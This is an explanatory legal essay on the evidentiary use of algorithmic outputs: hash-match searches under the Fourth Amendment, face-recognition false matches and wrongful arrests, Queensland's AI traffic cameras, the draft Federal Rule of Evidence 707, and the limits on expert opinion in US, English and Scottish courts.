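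The D.C. Circuit avoided the question for the same reason. It could not tell whether Johnson's videos were identical to known ones, and it knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search. Wisconsin's Supreme Court may have come close to accepting one in January 2026. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026), the court upheld an officer's viewing of a file that Snapchat had flagged using PhotoDNA. Microsoft helped design PhotoDNA to recognise altered copies as well as identical ones.

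Prosecutors also argue that users give up their privacy when they accept a company's terms of service. The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Blocker* (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit relied partly on such terms in May 2026. The Fourth Circuit had already rejected the argument, noting that hotel guests expect housekeeping, but not the police, to enter their rooms. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues more generally that a contract between private parties cannot define a person's rights against the government.

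Winning this argument has seldom helped a defendant. The Ninth Circuit vacated Wilson's conviction, but Maher's stood because the police had reasonably believed they needed no warrant. Lowers lost because officers found the crucial evidence months later, after several other steps. In Johnson's case, the detective opened three or four files and then applied for a warrant, which a magistrate refused to sign because he thought it unnecessary. The D.C. Circuit allowed the evidence because the detective had then relied on the magistrate's advice.

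The Supreme Court could settle the matter. The justices were to consider the Snapchat defendant's petition at their conference on 28 September, according to the docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026). In October, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues (2026), in *Blocker v. United States*, asked the court to rule on terms of service. They rely on *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the justices held in June that police conduct a search when they acquire a person's phone location data from Google.

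Until then, the sensible course is to get the warrant. The Second Circuit thought a hash match might well justify one, and the magistrate in Johnson's case found probable cause in an application that left out everything the detective had seen. Police had the Lowers files for more than six months before a detective opened any, so delay is a weak objection. The number of reports is a better one, since hundreds of thousands of warrant applications would be a heavy burden. Companies could remove most of that burden by having a reviewer open one file per report, but somebody would then have to look at a great deal of horrible material.

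### From the file to the person

A hash match can be correct and still lead police to search the wrong home. Google flagged 156 files in the Lowers account, and a reviewer opened 31 of them and found apparent abuse images in all 31. The national center traced the internet address to Bedford County, Virginia. Months later, officers there learned that it belonged to a house in Chesapeake, in another part of the state. Police searched the house, where a couple lived with children of 8 and 13, took ten devices and found nothing. They learned only from interviewing the father that an older son had moved out, and they later found the material at the son's flat.

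The search of the house was lawful given what the police knew, and the family turned out to be connected with the crime. But the flag concerned files in an account, so it could not show who had been using the account at the time.

In the Seventh Circuit opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026), the government concedes that a company's report alone is not probable cause to search the address it points to. The judges still upheld the warrant for Braun's home, without counting the agent's descriptions of images he had viewed without a warrant. They relied on the companies' record of accurate reports, an incriminating file name, and a 2015 police report that Braun's son had told a teacher he had seen his father chatting online with very young girls.

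Some of these three things are more useful as a check than others. The file name adds detail, but it came from one of the companies' reports, so it is not a separate source. The child's account concerned Braun himself and dated from five years before the match, so it did not depend on any software scanning his files.

### Ten innocent faces

Face recognition produces far more false matches than hashing. Suppose police search ten million photographs, each of a different person, with software that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. The search will produce about ten false candidates, even if the culprit's photograph isn't there. The number depends on the size of the database:

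| Photographs searched | Expected false candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | more than 99.99% |

An error rate of one in a million would be negligible for checking one traveller against one passport, but at that rate a search of ten billion photographs would return ten thousand false matches. Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, has collected tens of billions of photographs from the internet. A supplier can reduce the number of false matches by raising the threshold or showing only the best few results, but neither measure guarantees that the culprit is among the results shown.

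Suppose the culprit is in the database of ten million and the software finds him. The list then has eleven names, and if nothing else separates them, each person has a one in eleven chance of being the culprit. An officer can check eleven people in a few days, but does harm by taking the top name and looking only for evidence that confirms the match.

A witness's identification can add very little when a face search produced the suspect, because the software has already selected people who look like the culprit. Suppose a witness picks out the real culprit 60% of the time and an innocent suspect found by other means 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 12, so an identification would raise the chance that the suspect is the culprit from one in eleven to 55%. If a face search found the suspect, and the witness picks out an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the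 chance rises only to 13%. These percentages are invented, but a lookalike will fool a witness more often than a random stranger will.

Evidence independently corroborates a face match only if it could have turned out differently for an innocent person who looks like the culprit. Phone location, bank records, fingerprints and stolen goods all pass this test. A second officer's comparison of the same two photographs does not, nor does a line-up that police built around the match.

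### Leads that became arrests

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches. Software had matched a frame of the shop's video to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives had then shown a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams but had seen the theft only on the same video. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone solely on a face recognition result, or on a result followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up.

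Under a Maryland law passed the same year, a match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause or for identifying a person, and police must support it with additional, independently obtained evidence. The Detroit wording is more useful to an officer because it specifies the shortcut that had gone wrong. The phrase "additional evidence" alone would leave room to argue that a line-up counts.

Known wrongful arrests fall into two groups. In some, police had corroboration that depended on the match. In others, they apparently had none.

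| Arrest | What police had besides the match | Independent of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | A contractor who had watched the video picked him from photographs | No |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | The robbery victim picked her from photographs | No |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky, 2024 | Nothing, according to his lawsuit | None to assess |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, 2025 | Nothing, according to her lawsuit | None to assess |

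The woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her, and an officer could have noticed the difference at the door.

The Lipps case is the best documented of the recent ones. In spring 2025 a woman used fake identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran the photograph on one card through Clearview, which returned a picture of Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July while she was babysitting. She spent more than five months in custody, until prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve.

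Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* reports the woman's claim that no bank witness had identified her and that she had never been to North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. Her bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Any officer could have requested those records in an afternoon, before anyone sent marshals.

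According to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), which cites an ABC News report, Fargo's police chief later said that officers had believed the software also analysed the banks' security footage. It had analysed only the photograph on the card. The chief added that the person pictured on a false card is not necessarily the person who used it. Even a correct match would therefore have proved little, as with the Jacksonville supermarket manager whose photographs somebody else had copied.

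West Fargo police saw the same match but declined to seek charges because it was uncorroborated, according to the lawsuit described in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. One of their captains reportedly called face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort". The two forces had the same software result and were investigating the same crimes, so the outcomes differed because of what the officers required before acting.

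Osorio's case shows that a policy may not be enough. Florence police arrested him for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his lawsuit that the force's rules already treated matches only as leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Kentucky ruled in November that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officers from such suits. The allegations are still unproven, but the prospect of personal liability may change officers' habits more than another policy would.

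Nobody knows how common these wrongful arrests are. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the total at over a dozen in June, and by September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police accountability, knew of at least 16. Both are minimum figures because people usually discover that software was involved only if they have a lawyer and a good alibi. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about its use. Nobody can calculate an error rate either, because there is no count of the searches that led to correct arrests.

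### Cameras that look into cars

In July 2021, Queensland's transport department introduced roadside cameras that photograph drivers, with software that checks the photographs for people holding phones or not wearing seatbelts properly. A person reviews only the photographs the software flags, and decides whether each one shows an offence.

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) examines the state's AI traffic cameras. According to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*, which cites the audit, the software reduced the cases needing human review by 98%, and the state issued 114,000 fines. No police force could examine millions of photographs by eye, so this kind of enforcement could hardly exist without the software.

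Neither figure measures how often the software is wrong. Suppose the cameras take a million photographs and the software sends 20,000 to reviewers. At ten seconds each, the reviewers need about 56 hours, instead of about 2,800 for the full million. But the 20,000 might include 18,000 real offences or only 5,000. In the second case, 15,000 of the flags are false, and the innocent drivers depend entirely on the reviewers to avoid a fine. If the reviewers wrongly approve 2% of those false flags, 300 innocent people are fined.

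To judge the system, a driver or magistrate would need to know how many photographs the software flagged, how many of those the reviewers rejected, and how many fines the state later cancelled. The total number of fines issued is easier to publish than these figures, but less informative.

The reviewer looks at the same photograph as the software. That would be poor corroboration for a face match, but it is mostly adequate here because the question is what the photograph shows, and a person can recognise a wallet or a hand scratching an ear. If the picture is too blurred to tell, the reviewer should reject it. The photograph does not show for certain who was driving. The notice goes to the vehicle's registered owner, who can name someone else.

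The Queensland Audit Office criticised the department's management more than any errors. It found that the department oversaw the camera system itself but had no department-wide arrangements for managing the ethical risks of AI. The department replied that it had introduced the cameras before the state issued its AI policy. That explains how the gap arose, but the cameras had been running for four years by the time of the audit.

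A mistaken fine does much less harm than a mistaken arrest, and a driver can contest it using the photograph. But contesting a fine takes time, and some innocent people will pay because that is easier. Even small fines need a low error rate when a state imposes them on a very large number of people.

### Checking before acting

Before police or officials do something that a person cannot refuse, someone should make a check that is cheap compared with the harm and independent of the flag. What this means depends on the part of the system that is likely to be wrong:

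- **For a hash match**, the file is nearly always what the company says it is. The doubtful part is who uploaded it, so police should look for evidence about the account and the people at the address before they search a home.
- **For a face match**, the identity itself is doubtful. Police need something other than resemblance before they ask for an arrest warrant, and they should tell the judge that the name came from software.
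- **For a camera flag**, a person should examine the photograph before the fine goes out and should reject it if it is unclear.

Police will sometimes have good reason to act faster, for instance if a child is in immediate danger, and American law already allows for emergencies. None of the arrests in the table involved an emergency. Police who have been investigating a fraud or theft for weeks can wait another day for a bank statement.

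The police force should also record each check, including the flags that people rejected. If it records only correct matches, it cannot calculate its precision, and it will not notice if one camera angle or one group of people produces most of the false matches. A simple record is enough if it gives the image, the software and threshold, the candidates the software returned, and who rejected each one and why.

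Such a record can also protect a particular suspect. West Fargo's officers had looked at the match to Angela Lipps and decided it was not enough to charge her. If Fargo's detective had been required to attach a record of that decision to the warrant application, the judge would have read it before signing.

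## Getting a classifier's output admitted as evidence

In a US federal court, how much one side must prove before the jury can hear a classifier's output depends on which witness it calls. If the witness is an expert who relied on the program, that side has to convince the judge that the program is reliable. It may not have to if the witness is a police officer who uploaded a photograph and read the answer off the screen.

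### The test for expert evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The witness needs suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side calling the witness, known as the proponent, must also show the judge that:

1. the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
2. the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
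3. reliable principles and methods produced it; and
4. the opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

For a classifier, the third requirement mostly concerns the software, and the fourth its use in the particular case. A face-matching program that does well on clear portraits might meet the third requirement but fail the fourth because police gave it a blurred still taken from above.

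Since December 2023, Rule 702 has explicitly required the proponent to show that expert testimony more likely than not meets its requirements. The Supreme Court had adopted that standard for admissibility questions in 1987, but many courts still treated the rule's requirements as matters of weight, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). They let the jury hear a doubtful expert and decide how much to believe. The new wording makes clear that the judge must first decide whether the requirements are met. The committee that drafts these rules, chaired by Judge Jesse Furman, works slowly. It approved a draft of the 2023 change for public comment in April 2021, according to a committee report reproduced by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025).

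Judges assess reliability with a list of questions from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), a Supreme Court case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects:

- Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it and journals published it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Does the relevant scientific community generally accept it?

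No single answer is decisive, and judges may consider other factors. Some state courts, including New York's, still ask mainly whether a method is generally accepted.

### A DNA program under the test

In United States v. Gissantaner (2021), a federal appeals court applied these questions to software. Police in Battle Creek, Michigan, found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's housemate. Gissantaner had a felony conviction, so he could not lawfully possess a gun. The DNA on the pistol was a mixture from three people, and the state police laboratory analysed it with a program called STRmix. The program gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of Gissantaner having contributed.

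The trial judge appointed two experts and then excluded the result. One problem was that the contribution prosecutors attributed to Gissantaner made up only 7% of the mixture, which amounted to eight or nine cells. In 2016 a council of scientists advising President Obama had concluded that the published tests supported programs like STRmix for three-person mixtures only if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Two years later, Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues pooled results from 31 laboratories that had tried STRmix on 2,825 mixtures, many of them harder than the council's limit allowed. Some of these researchers had helped develop the program, and critics said that outsiders should test it.

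The Sixth Circuit reversed the trial judge. Scientists can test STRmix by giving it mixtures whose contributors they know, and they had done this many times. Journals had published the results, and the FBI and many other laboratories used the program. In a study the court cited on error rates, STRmix excluded 99.1% of 300,000 people known not to be in a mixture. It wrongly supported including the other 0.9%, about 2,700 people, but mostly with low likelihood ratios. The court thought Gissantaner could put his remaining criticisms to the jury.

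The study is good evidence that STRmix seldom implicates the wrong person, but it cannot confirm a figure as high as 49 million directly. If a program calculates its likelihood ratios correctly, at most one non-contributor in 49 million will score that high. Testing this would take far more than 300,000 people. Even if none of the 300,000 had scored anywhere near 49 million, the usual statistical rule of thumb would show only that such errors happen less than about once in 100,000 tries:

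3 ÷ 300,000 = 1 in 100,000

That is still a very low error rate, and the court had good reason to find the program reliable in general. The 7% contribution is the harder part of the case because it concerns the fourth requirement. A judge who applies the 2023 wording should look for tests on mixtures with similarly small contributions and decide whether those tests are good enough before the jury hears the number. What the expert may say about the number is a separate question.

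### The officer who "pressed the button"

Rule 702 covers witnesses who testify as experts. It applied to STRmix because a laboratory expert was going to testify about it. Furman's committee worries about a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. Rule 702 would not cover that witness, who claims no expertise.

Other rules don't clearly fill the gap. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, but the officer can answer that the opinion is the software's. The hearsay rule usually stops a witness from repeating someone else's out-of-court statement to prove that it is true, but it applies only to statements by people. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a marker on a Google Earth map was not hearsay because the program had placed it there. The court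 said that concerns about machine error should be addressed under the authentication rules, which require a party to show that an item is what the party claims.

To authenticate the output of a computer process, the proponent needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the process gives accurate results. A written certificate can replace a live witness, but according to the committee, it doesn't establish reliability by the standard that applies to experts. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) warns civil lawyers that a party can usually present an AI projection of damages by meeting this authentication standard, without a hearing on whether the projection is reliable.

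### Two drafts of Rule 707

In May 2025 the committee voted 8–1 to publish a draft Rule 707 for public comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. The draft applied to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a witness. A judge could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements.

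The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. In May 2026 the committee discussed a substantially different version.

| | August 2025 text | May 2026 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated" evidence | Products of "artificial intelligence" |
| Exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof |
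| Reliability | Refers to Rule 702's four requirements | Writes out the four requirements |
| Expert | Does not require one | Ordinarily requires one to establish admissibility |
| Notice | Does not mention it | Requires reasonable notice to the other side |

The committee dropped "machine-generated" because the term could have covered faxes, emails and data copied from a phone. It took its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 statute, which refers to machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It also deleted the exemption for simple instruments such as thermometers, which many commenters found vague. The redraft instead exempts facts so well established that a judge can accept them without evidence. The committee's example was a distance from Google Maps.

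The committee considered three versions of the rule on experts. The first always required an expert to establish reliability, and the third also required one to testify at trial. Members preferred the second, under which the proponent ordinarily must provide an expert, but the judge may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances". A draft note to the rule gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, took "provide" to mean that an expert's written statement could be enough.

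Under the note, judges should also ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its answer, the judge should usually exclude the answer, unless the proponent has an expert describe the system's training and show through validation studies that it rarely errs. The exception is sensible because researchers can count how often a large neural network misidentifies faces, even though nobody can fully explain how it recognises them.

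The notice duty has no fixed deadline, but the proponent must tell the other side early enough to give it a fair chance to respond. Roth wanted an exception for good cause because defendants may not discover before trial that they need an expert.

Under the version that members preferred, an expert could persuade the judge before trial and never appear before the jury, who would then hear the software's conclusion with nobody to cross-examine about it. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged the committee to consider whether anyone could test such evidence properly at trial. The committee's note suggests that the opponent could present reports, data or its own expert, and that the judge could warn jurors not to assume a machine is right. A warning is a weak substitute for questioning someone who knows where the system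 fails. The third version would have avoided the problem, but only by making Rule 707 almost the same as Rule 702.

### Is the rule too broad, or unnecessary?

The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that the published text would subject location data and surveillance footage to the strict standard for experts, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The redraft partly addresses this concern. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, offered the committee a more useful distinction. A program that copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but one that searches them for patterns or relationships does an expert's work.

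The new wording may not cover the same tools. The Department of Justice objected that many tools courts commonly accept combine AI with other technology. The definition could also lead to arguments over whether a DNA program like STRmix, which uses a statistical model that people designed, counts as AI. The court needs to know the program's error rate either way. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth had suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That seems better because judges can tell whether an output is a conclusion without deciding what kind of software produced it.

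The department also considers the rule redundant. It told the committee that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how the parties present evidence. The Vermont Judiciary records that a state subcommittee reached a similar view in December 2024 and recommended no changes to the state's rules. But a judge may choose not to require an expert. Roth told the committee that under the present rules a judge could admit an analytical conclusion through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702. None of the rules the department relies on plainly forbids this.

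Some opponents argued nearly the reverse. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation approved of the aim but thought the published text would encourage unreliable evidence. Several commenters feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would invite parties to leave the expert out. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". The redraft's presumption in favour of an expert answers the concern more fully.

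Another dispute was whether to borrow Rule 702's standards. Testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) urged it to write standards specifically for machines, because judges would otherwise have to adapt language about human experts to algorithms. The committee was concerned that the same output would then face one set of standards if an expert testified about it and another if nobody did. The committee's argument is stronger, because it can explain in its note how the four requirements apply to software, whereas two sets of standards would encourage parties to decide whether to call an expert based on which set was easier to meet.

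### Cost and timing

Experts on complex AI systems are expensive, and some commenters said the rule would favour parties with more money. A small business might have to abandon a sound AI analysis of its losses because it couldn't afford an expert. The exception for other proof would help if a good independent study of the product already existed, and a written statement from an expert costs less than testimony in court. Other commenters expected lawyers to use the rule to delay cases.

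The present rules also impose a cost, but on the other party. If a prosecutor can present a face match through an officer, the defendant has to find and pay someone to explain what is wrong with it. In a criminal case, the government usually has more money and easier access to the supplier, so it makes sense for the government to pay. The argument about cost is stronger in civil cases between a poor plaintiff and a large company.

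People also disagree about whether parties are already offering AI evidence without an expert. The Department of Justice told the committee that it anticipated this but had not seen it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association commented that it is happening now, especially in criminal cases. Owens said that federal defenders were already encountering it, and Law360 reports that both civil and criminal lawyers had warned of judges accepting AI evidence at face value. The American College of Trial Lawyers, whose members work on both sides, also endorsed the rule, because AI outputs often serve the same purpose as expert testimony.

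Nobody has counted the cases in which judges see genuine AI output without an expert. The figure commentators quote most often, 15 judges out of 931, comes from a survey about deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images passed off as real), so it doesn't show whether such cases are occurring. They would be hard to count anyway, because an officer who describes a match as an ordinary computer result may give nobody a reason to object. The defenders' reports are better evidence than the department's failure to notice a problem, since defence lawyers have more reason to look for one, but they don't measure how often it happens.

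### The October panels and the current status

The committee decided in May not to publish the redraft before hearing from technical experts and trial lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

The panels met in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, so changing "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" had not settled the argument about how broad the rule should be. The committee also heard about a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for recordings that one side says are deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that experts from OpenAI and Meta described at the meeting how hard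 deepfakes are becoming to detect.

Overley (2026) reported for Law360 that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Rule 707 is therefore still a draft that no federal court has to apply. A lawyer can still suggest questions from the committee's note to a judge, since the current rules don't stop a judge from asking them.

### Treating the software's answer as hearsay

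Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the committee has chosen the wrong rule to extend, and would instead extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming Harvard Law Review article. Bellin agrees with the committee that the current rules leave a gap. No rule squarely prevents a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had reached the same conclusion, the hearsay rule would normally stop the witness from repeating it.

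Judges could still admit some AI statements, because hearsay law has many exceptions for statements that are likely to be reliable or that courts particularly need. Judges and lawyers also use the hearsay rule constantly, while most of them are unfamiliar with hearings on software validation. Any trial lawyer would object if an officer began a sentence with "the computer told me".

Furman's committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit for AI evidence because the usual remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The objection is reasonable, but it matters less if the aim is to keep unsupported answers out. A bigger difficulty is that the hearsay exceptions were written for human speakers. One admits statements that someone blurted out in shock, on the theory that there was no time to make up a lie, which makes no sense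 for a face-matching system. Judges would mostly have to rely on the residual exception, which covers statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, so they would still have to ask about testing and error rates.

Bellin's definition would also need to distinguish AI from other software, a problem the October panellists could not resolve. The distinction might be easier to draw for a chatbot's answer in plain English than for a number on a laboratory printout.

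### Ontario's civil rules

Ontario is closer to having a rule. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent a proposal to the province's attorney general. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that in November a member of the drafting subcommittee expected the final text imminently.

In 2025 the subcommittee consulted lawyers on a definition of AI, duties for parties who present AI-generated evidence, a way to challenge its authenticity, and a process for AI output in an expert's report. The framework requires parties to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. That goes further than the American redraft, which requires notice and treats the information given to the opponent as one of several factors for the judge to consider. The framework would also apply when an expert testifies, whereas Rule 707 would leave those cases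 to Rule 702.

If a party challenges the authenticity of AI-generated evidence, the subcommittee's proposal would exclude it unless the party presenting it shows, on the balance of probabilities, that its value as proof exceeds its prejudicial effect. The comparable American draft on deepfakes uses the clearer test of whether the item is more likely than not authentic.

In Ontario, the Toronto Lawyers' Association also objected that new rules would be redundant because existing rules, statutes and case law could handle AI evidence. Lawyers who regularly deal with deepfakes disagreed. The new rules would govern only civil litigation, so they would not help a defendant whom police identified through a face search.

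### A ruling on a face match

Suppose federal prosecutors charge a man with robbing a bank. A ceiling camera recorded a blurred image of the robber. An officer used software to compare it with ten million photographs, and the software put the defendant first on a list of twenty candidates. The prosecutor wants the officer to tell the jury that "the system identified the defendant", and the defence objects. The officer knows how to run a search but doesn't know the software's threshold or error rate. The only test result is the supplier's claim of 99% accuracy on clear portraits.

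Under the current rules, the match is relevant. The officer can describe the search, and a judge might find that description and the supplier's claim enough to authenticate the match. The hearsay objection fails because no person made the statement. The defence can reasonably argue under Rule 701 that the officer is presenting an expert conclusion without any expertise, but the judge could reject that argument. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The judge should exclude the match on that ground, since the jury would hear a confident identification and have no way to tell how often such identifications are wrong. But another judge could admit it with a warning, and an appeals court might well defer to either ruling.

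**Under the redraft of Rule 707**, the prosecutor must give notice and show that the match meets the four requirements. A reliable match would probably help the jury, but the prosecutor has no evidence that the system works on blurred images taken from above. The 99% figure comes from clear portraits and doesn't measure how often the system returns a stranger when the robber's photograph is missing from the database. The prosecutor has no expert and no convincing validation study to justify an exception, so the judge should exclude the match. The ruling might change if an expert produced independent tests on similar images. Those tests would need to use a database of about ten million photographs, since a smaller one would produce fewer false candidates.

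Under Bellin's proposal, the system's answer is hearsay because the prosecutor is using it to prove that the defendant is the man in the picture. If the existing hearsay exceptions stayed the same, the public records exception would not help, since it generally doesn't let prosecutors use police findings against a defendant. The residual exception requires trustworthiness, which nobody has shown. It also requires the statement to be more useful than other evidence the prosecutor could reasonably get, and the prosecutor could have asked a trained examiner to compare the faces. The judge should therefore exclude the match.

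The prosecutor might then offer the classifier's output to explain why police began investigating the defendant instead. Hearsay law often allows this, because the jury does not need to believe a tip to understand that officers acted on it. The judge should let the officer say only that police received a lead, because jurors who hear that the lead was a computer match are likely to treat it as an identification, even if the judge tells them not to.

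## How far an expert may go in saying what the output means

When a judge admits a classifier's output through an expert, courts still limit what the expert may say about it. A DNA analyst may know how strongly a result links the defendant to a sample, but has no special insight into whether the defendant is lying or had a motive. Courts therefore confine expert opinion to matters on which jurors need help, expect experts to show how they reached their conclusions, and leave a few questions to the jury alone.

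### Matters that jurors can judge for themselves

Terence Turner killed his girlfriend with a hammer in October 1973. He said she had just told him she had slept with two other men while he was in prison and that her unborn child was not his. His defence was provocation, and his barrister wanted a psychiatrist to tell the jury why this account was believable and why Turner had reacted as he did. The trial judge refused, and the Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *R v Turner (Terence)* (1974). Lord Justice Lawton reasoned that jurors already know that people in love can fly into a rage. If jurors can reach a conclusion from the proven facts without help, an expert's opinion is unnecessary. It may also do harm, since jurors may think impressive qualifications make an expert's opinion about normal behaviour more useful than their own.

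A program that claimed to detect lies from a witness's face or voice would conflict with this rule, because jurors decide whom to believe. The rule clearly allows an expert to interpret a mixture of three people's DNA, since no juror could do so unaided. Face comparison is a harder case. Jurors recognise faces every day, but psychologists have repeatedly found that people are bad at matching photographs of strangers. English courts admit expert evidence on the subject, which seems right given those findings.

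Lawton also said that a party must prove the facts behind an expert's opinion. Turner's psychiatrist had relied mostly on Turner and his family in describing him as even-tempered, but Turner had convictions for carrying an offensive weapon and for assault with intent to rob. For a classifier, the facts to be proved include the input. Before an expert explains a face match, somebody has to prove that the photograph came from the shop's camera on the night of the theft.

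### The age of a person in a picture

A jury convicted Michael Land, who sold obscene videos by mail order, of possessing indecent photographs of a child. Nobody knew the identities or ages of the young people in the videos, and Land argued that the prosecution should have called a paediatrician. The Independent's *Jury can decide age of child in indecent photograph* (1997) reports that the Court of Appeal held in R v Land that, because people reach puberty at different ages, the jury was as well placed as an expert to decide whether someone was under 16. The court added that expert evidence on the point would have been inadmissible from either side.

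The court was comparing jurors with paediatricians, so the answer could change if software did clearly better than jurors. Parliament has since raised the age limit for these offences to 18, which makes the jury's task harder and strengthens the case for help. But the software would have to be accurate near the limit. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of three years, and every age is equally likely beforehand. If it estimates that someone is 16, there is still about a 25% chance that the person is 18 or older, which is too much doubt for a conviction. If it estimates 10, the chance is about 0.4%, but jurors can see for themselves that a ten-year-old is a child.

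An expert presenting such an estimate should therefore give a range of ages and the results of tests on similar pictures of people from similar backgrounds. Even then, the estimate comes from the same picture the jurors are looking at. A date of birth is much more useful because it gives them information they can't get from the picture. In a 2023 appeal summarised by ICLR, a law reporting service, the judges held that prosecutors who know the true age of a person pictured should disclose the age itself if it is 16 or over.

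Some offences depend on how old a person looks. In *Police v Peter Melbourne Kennedy* (1998), a case in the Supreme Court of South Australia, the offence covered pictures of anyone "apparently" under 16. Two doctors examined two magazines. One judged age from general appearance and thought some of the people were under 16. The other relied on a published study of puberty and would give an opinion only on people whose physical development he could assess. He thought all of them were probably over 16. The magistrate preferred the more scientific method, refused to rely on impressions, and dismissed the case.

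Justice Bleby reversed the decision because the magistrate had let the doctor decide a question she should have decided herself. He accepted that an expert might occasionally help by pointing out relevant features, but held that the court must decide how old someone appears. He then looked at the magazines himself and found the charge proved. Software trained on people's real ages would not help much with a law about apparent age, because a 19-year-old can look 15.

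### Letting the court check the opinion

In *Davie v Magistrates of Edinburgh* (1952), householders blamed damage to their homes on blasting for a new sewer. Scotland's Court of Session held that a court need not accept an expert's opinion, even if no other expert contradicts it. In a passage quoted in a case summary, the judges described the expert's duty as giving the judge or jury the "necessary scientific criteria" for testing the expert's conclusions. The judge or jury then applies those criteria to the facts.

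In Kennedy v Cordia (2016), the UK Supreme Court went further than the Australian court. A home carer slipped on an icy path in Glasgow, sued her employer, and called an engineer who had studied anti-slip attachments for shoes. She won at trial, but the Scottish appeal judges thought the trial judge had let the engineer decide the case for him. The Supreme Court disagreed because the judge had used the engineer's evidence to reach his own decision. It also said that an expert opinion with no explanation behind it is "worthless".

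An expert should tell the jury more than "in my opinion the match is correct." The expert should say what score the two pictures received, how often pairs of pictures of different people scored as high in tests, and what about these pictures might make the score less reliable.

The Supreme Court also distinguished specialised facts from opinions. An expert may present specialised facts if they are likely to help the court, but may give an opinion only if it is necessary. An expert who says that the program compared two pictures and gave a score of 0.87 is reporting a fact. If the expert then says that the pictures show the same man, that is an opinion, and the expert has to justify drawing it from the score.

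Scottish judges still enforce these limits. In a 2025 case about a motorcycle that hit a parked lorry, the sheriff gave a forensic engineer's conclusions minimal weight because his method was poor, according to the Expert Witness Institute. The engineer had also written as though he were deciding the case.

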